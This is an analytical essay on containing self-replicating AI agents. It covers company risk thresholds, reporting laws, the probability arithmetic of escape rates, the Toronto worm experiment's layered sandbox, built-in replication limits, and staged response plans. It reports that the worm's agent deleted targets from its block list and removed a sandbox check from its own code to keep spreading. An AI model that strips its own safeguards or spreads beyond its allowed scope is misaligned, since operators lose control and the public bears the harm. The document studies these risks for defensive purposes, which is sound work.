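Leading AI companies publish policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger its stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in version 2.0 (2024), meaning it did not by itself require those safeguards, and dropped it from the thresholds for them in version 3.0 (2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and includes rules for risk reports and their external review. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

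OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* divides dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" in the Research Categories, which cover capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The company promised to develop threat models and better tests for these capabilities.

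Replication needs its own threshold, and the 2026 experiments are a good reason to restore one. Cybersecurity is still a tracked category, but tracking it can miss improvements in replication. In Palisade's tests, Claude became much better at copying models without becoming better at breaking into machines. Replicators often have to break in, but an agent can also copy itself to a server it has rented.

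The companies also judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company. Experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) thought the models might have entered a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a temporary halt. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The two statements may concern different models, but outsiders were the first to ask whether a threshold had been crossed, and they had no power to make the company answer. NASA had the same weakness in 1969, when the Lunar Receiving Laboratory's interim director certified his own laboratory.

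The EU's AI Act mentions self-replicating models among the risks that the most capable general-purpose models may pose. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model. They must define levels of risk by what a model can do and decide which levels are acceptable. They must also report, within five days, any serious security breach in which a model copies out its own weights.

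California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident under this law. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. If a replicator's population doubled every three days, as in the forecast for household devices, it would double by New York's deadline and grow 32-fold by California's.

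Each of these numbers is either the size of a disaster or a deadline for reporting one, and none of them limits the probability of an escape.

### Why one in a million is not enough

One in a million is a strict limit for Mars samples partly because there will be so few missions. AI agents may run far more often. Call each run of an agent on a task a session, and suppose for illustration that there are a billion sessions a year. If each has a probability $p$ of releasing a replicator, the expected number of releases among $N$ sessions is

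$$E = Np = 10^9 \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000.$$

Suppose a regulator wanted no more than 0.01 expected releases a year, or one a century. The limit per session would have to be

$$p = \frac{0.01}{10^9} = 10^{-11},$$

or one in 100 billion.

Nobody could confirm such a low rate by running agents and counting escapes. By the same calculation as for probit 9, if $n$ independent sessions pass without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence (the rule of three). To show that $p$ is no higher than $10^{-11}$, a developer would need $3 \times 10^{11}$ sessions without a release, or 300 years of the assumed traffic.

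| Sessions per year | Expected releases at one in a million each | Limit per session for 0.01 releases a year | Test sessions needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

Not every release becomes an outbreak, since the copy might lose its server or fail to find another. If one release in 1,000 led to an established population, a thousand releases would produce one outbreak on average. A regulator could therefore allow more releases, but it would be relying on an establishment rate that nobody has measured on the open internet and that will probably rise as models improve.

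COSPAR once divided a total risk of contaminating Mars among the spacefaring nations. A regulator could try to divide the 0.01 releases among companies in the same way. This might work for the few large companies that run their own models, because they can count their sessions. A company whose traffic doubled would have to halve its risk per session to stay within its share. The scheme would miss open-weight models, whose sessions nobody counts. COSPAR also assumed a fixed period of exploration and a rough number of missions, whereas AI use has no end date.

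Developers can reduce the number of sessions that need the strictest limit. If only one session in 1,000 gave an agent both open internet access and permission to rent machines, the limit for those million sessions would be 1 in 100 million, which is still too low to test directly.

Separate barriers help more, because four independent barriers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, would all fail together only once in a trillion sessions ($10^{-12}$). A developer could test each barrier with about 3,000 failure-free trials, or 12,000 altogether, instead of 300 billion. But as with laboratories, the calculation breaks down if one event can defeat every barrier at once. If there were a one-in-a-million chance per session that an engineer opens a connection around all four, the expected number of releases would return to about 1,000 a year. Developers should not treat the calculated $10^{-12}$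 as a measured failure rate, but they can use it in design as a reason to spend money on barriers that different people run, that rely on different software and that no single password can open.

### Barriers outside the agent's reach

The University of Toronto's worm experiment included a working example of such barriers. Guan and colleagues simulated each computer with a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a computer and runs on a real one. They expected the worm to take full control of the virtual machines, and wrote that "agent-controlled code must never be trusted to enforce its own sandbox". They therefore put the protections that mattered on the real machines.

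They used four layers:

- A filter on the host machines blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines except a few permitted kinds.
- A second system imitated the web. When the worm tried to download software, it received a stored copy, and the request never left the laboratory.
- The servers themselves could not open connections to the internet.
- The worm had to obtain a permit before starting, so that a researcher could not launch it by accident on an ordinary laptop.

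Other programs watched these rules, and one checked a critical network setting every 60 seconds and restored it if it had changed. Guan and colleagues say the permit guards only against accidents, because anyone with the source code could remove it.

The worm's behaviour justified this design, because the agent removed two safeguards without being told to. The worm's code contained a list of machines it was not allowed to attack, and on several occasions the agent deleted its intended target from the list, though the outer layers still contained the worm. Another check, meant to confirm that the worm was inside a virtual machine, sometimes failed by mistake and stopped new copies from starting. The agent found the check in its own code, removed it and tried again successfully.

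The researchers also made mistakes. In one run they accidentally packaged administrator passwords for the simulated network with the worm, which found them and spread rapidly. They then tried to stop every agent by hand but missed one that still had the passwords, and a second outbreak followed. A review also found that one filtering rule could have let the virtual machines send forged, one-way messages to a few services on the host. The flaw was minor and the researchers saw no escape, but they found it only after the experiments had ended.

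The worm did not escape in any of the 15 main week-long runs. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with an escape rate as high as 18% per run, so confidence in the laboratory has to come mostly from examining its design. Guan and colleagues recommend that experts review containment plans separately from the science, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. This review would cost little compared with the experiments, and people who do not need the experiment to go ahead would make the decision.

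Full isolation suits dangerous tests better than everyday use. An agent needs the real internet to book a customer's flight, so companies that sell agents have to give up some of these layers of isolation. That makes it tempting to build limits into the agent itself.

### Limits built into the replicator

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a way to stop physical machines from multiplying without end. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, wants to use such machines to build industry on the Moon. The limit is modeled on telomeres, the caps on our chromosomes that get shorter when a cell divides. Each machine would carry a strip of blank memory cells. Before making a copy, it would physically remove one memory cell, and its offspring would inherit the shorter strip. Copying would stop when none were left.

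If each machine makes $r$ offspring per generation, the population after $i$ generations is

$$P = (1+r)^i.$$

With two offspring and 13 generations, this gives $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million machines, and the limit must work in every one. If each counter had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in a way that its descendants inherited, one or two lineages would probably escape the limit, and each could keep growing indefinitely. Ellery points out that biology has the same problem, since many cancers keep dividing by rebuilding their telomeres. The design also includes a stored virus that would disable a machine's control circuits if the machine tried to make too many offspring.

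Engineers can also withhold something the machines need. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, suggest making the lunar machines depend on salt from Earth and on metals from a central store on the Moon. Ellery later noted that this would not work for a probe travelling between stars, because nobody could cut it off. Withholding supplies would not stop an open-weight model on somebody else's computer either.

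Fish farmers already build a limit on reproduction into grass carp, which people stock in ponds and lakes to eat water weeds. Fertile carp that escape can breed in rivers, so farmers treat the eggs with heat or pressure to produce triploids, which have three sets of chromosomes instead of two and are functionally sterile. The treatment sometimes fails, and fertile fish look the same as sterile ones, so farmers test the blood of every fish.

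The US Fish and Wildlife Service then checks their work. Under its *Inspection Program*, an inspector watches the farmer retest 120 fish chosen at random from a lot of up to 6,000. If even one is fertile, the whole lot fails and the farmer must test every fish again. The service charges 36 cents for each certified fish shipped.

The second check can easily miss fertile fish. If one fertile fish remains among 6,000, a sample of 120 will include it only 2% of the time. Even if all 120 are sterile, up to 2.5% of the lot, or 150 fish, could be fertile (the 95% upper bound by the rule of three). The certificate is therefore unreliable unless the farmer has done the first round of tests properly.

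The farmers' record is good but not perfect. *Triploid Grass Carp Failure Rate* (Freeze 2007), a letter from a fish farmer, cites federal data from Arkansas in which inspectors rechecked 121,080 fish over four years and found 11 fertile ones, or about one in 11,000. In the last of those years they found none among 26,400, although at the four-year average rate there was a 9% chance of finding none. At one in 11,000, a million certified fish would include about 90 fertile ones. *Invasive Asian Carps in North America* raises the same concern about black carp, a related species, because even a low rate of fertile fish passing the screening could add up to a substantial number if farmers distribute enough fish.

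Freeze adds that in 24 years, grass carp had not reproduced in any watershed stocked only with triploids. He had a commercial interest, but his explanation is plausible. A stray fertile fish has to survive to maturity and find a fertile mate. An AI copy needs no mate, so 90 failures among a million copies would mean 90 chances to start a population.

Certification also doesn't cover what happens after the fish leave the farm. MICRA (2016), a group of agencies that manage fisheries in the Mississippi basin, noted that the federal programme has no authority over shipping and distribution, where states had reported violations. A certificate for an AI model would have a similar gap if it covered the model as released but not changes users later made to it.

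A built-in counter is even weaker in software. Ellery's machine would have to remove a physical part to disable its counter, while an agent's counter is a number in a file. An agent that deletes a target from its block list could presumably reset its counter too, so the limit should be kept where the agent can't edit it.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, describes a limit that could meet this condition. Suppose each agent asks to start $b$ new agents, and the system approves a share $a$ of the requests. Each agent then starts

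$$R = ab$$

others on average. The population can keep growing once $a$ exceeds $1/b$. If every agent makes five requests, the threshold is 20%. Approving 10% gives an $R$ of 0.5, and the population dies out, while approving 30% gives an $R$ of 1.5. Above the threshold, turning down individual requests only slows the growth, and Takashita concludes that nothing but a finite budget of activations will contain it. A cloud provider could, for example, allow a customer's agents 100 starts in total and keep the tally on its own computers. This would be cheap and easy to test. It would fail if an agent broke into machines outside the account, so it suits agents on rented servers better than worms.

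A partial limit on a replicator is useful as one barrier among several when it has a known failure rate. Managers of the carp programme, for example, know roughly how often sterilisation fails. Their programme is a good counterexample to Ellery and Eiben's warning that partial control is worse than none because people would wrongly believe they were in charge.

### AI counterparts and their costs

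Five practices from planetary protection and biosecurity have fairly close counterparts in AI.

| Practice | AI counterpart | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category by destination | Stricter safeguards for agents that can act on the open internet than for those confined to one organisation | Less useful agents, and staff time to classify them | Someone can connect a confined agent to a wider network |
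| Hold until shown safe | No release of weights until outside reviewers have tested whether copies run and spread | Delayed products and less open research | Another developer may release a similar model |
| Border checks | Model hubs check uploads for replication software; cloud providers verify customers and look for automated rentals | False alarms, slower service and less privacy | Stolen machines and private file transfers avoid both |
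| Rapid response | A team on call with authority to close accounts and disconnect machines within hours | Staff, drills and some mistaken shutdowns | No team has authority over every machine |
| Search after removal | Repeated searches with a measured detection sensitivity, by people who did not do the clean-up | Spending that continues after the danger seems over | Copies on disconnected drives remain out of reach |

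*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings in which AI agents operate. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and in the third, agents work on public infrastructure with no central authority. COSPAR's categories depend on how much a world matters to the study of life. For self-replicating AI, it is more useful to classify settings by who can act when something goes wrong, as this report does. A company can shut down every agent on its own network, but on the open internet it may be able to stop only its own agents.

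The hold is the most valuable of the five for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Its drawbacks are also the easiest to underestimate, since researchers use open models to study safety and small companies build on them. A developer could limit these drawbacks by reserving the full hold for models that succeed in replicating in a first test, as COSPAR reserves its strictest return rules for worlds that might have life.

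Border checks for AI would catch less than biosecurity checks at ports. The Toronto worm ran on an ordinary open-weight model that Guan and colleagues had not altered, so a model hub that scanned the weights would have found nothing wrong. The dangerous part was the software around the model, which could be distributed separately. Cloud providers would have to deal with many false alarms. If one rental in a million came from a replicator, and an automatic check flagged 99% of those and 0.1% of honest rentals, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. A provider could reasonably ask all flagged customers to prove who they are, but not cut them all off. It should also re-check a random sample of the customers it has cleared, as New Zealand does with air passengers, to estimate how much it misses.

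The Toronto experiment gives an early measure of how quickly defenders must respond. The worm took about five days to reach half of its small, undefended network because the model had to reason through hundreds of steps for each target. Defenders would have had time to act, but Guan and colleagues expect such worms to spread faster as models and hardware improve. A team that needs days to get permission to disconnect a machine is therefore already too slow.

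Because the worm could rewrite its own code, the researchers did not trust the logs it produced, so they also connected to each machine directly and looked for running copies. Searchers should do the same after a real outbreak.

### Containment first, then neutralisation

When prevention fails, responders have to stop the spread before they can remove every copy. Gruetzemacher's plan for catastrophic incidents follows this order. In these incidents, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The first step, containment, cuts off what the AI depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. This step succeeds if the AI can no longer operate freely, even if it survives. The second step, neutralisation, removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. Biosecurity services separate containment from eradication in much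 the same way.

Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from attacks by the AI itself, and divides each type into three classes of severity. An accident might involve many agents that interact too fast for people to follow. Breaking the connection between them should end it, so accidents call for automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when share prices crash. An adversarial AI would adapt to each measure, so officials would need a planned series of increasingly strong ones.

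| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems and countermeasure AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks and emergency limits on computing | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing power and an international response |
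| 2 | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

A replicator released by a criminal doesn't fit neatly into either column. The release is deliberate, but the program may be too simple to adapt to what defenders do. Responders will often not know what they are facing in the first hours. They should probably start with circuit-breakers anyway, because a mistaken cut-off is easy to reverse and a delay may let the population double. Gruetzemacher thinks that companies and governments could install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas the stronger measures would need legal authority at the level of national security.

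Neutralisation may be simple after an accident, if disabling one faulty connection is enough. It could be very hard after an attack, for the same reasons that the last rat or infected TV box is hard to find. Officials would also face growing pressure to restore services before the search was complete.

Gruetzemacher therefore treats resilience as part of the defence. Engineers can make some systems harder for an AI to take over, for instance by using hardware that rejects commands without a person's cryptographic approval, or by installing physical switches to shut down power plants. Governments can also stockpile food and medicine and provide backup power, so that a shutdown does less harm. NASA's plans for Apollo put human life ahead of quarantine, and officials deciding whether to cut off a city's network would probably do the same. They would be more willing to keep the network off until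 the search was finished if hospitals could still function.
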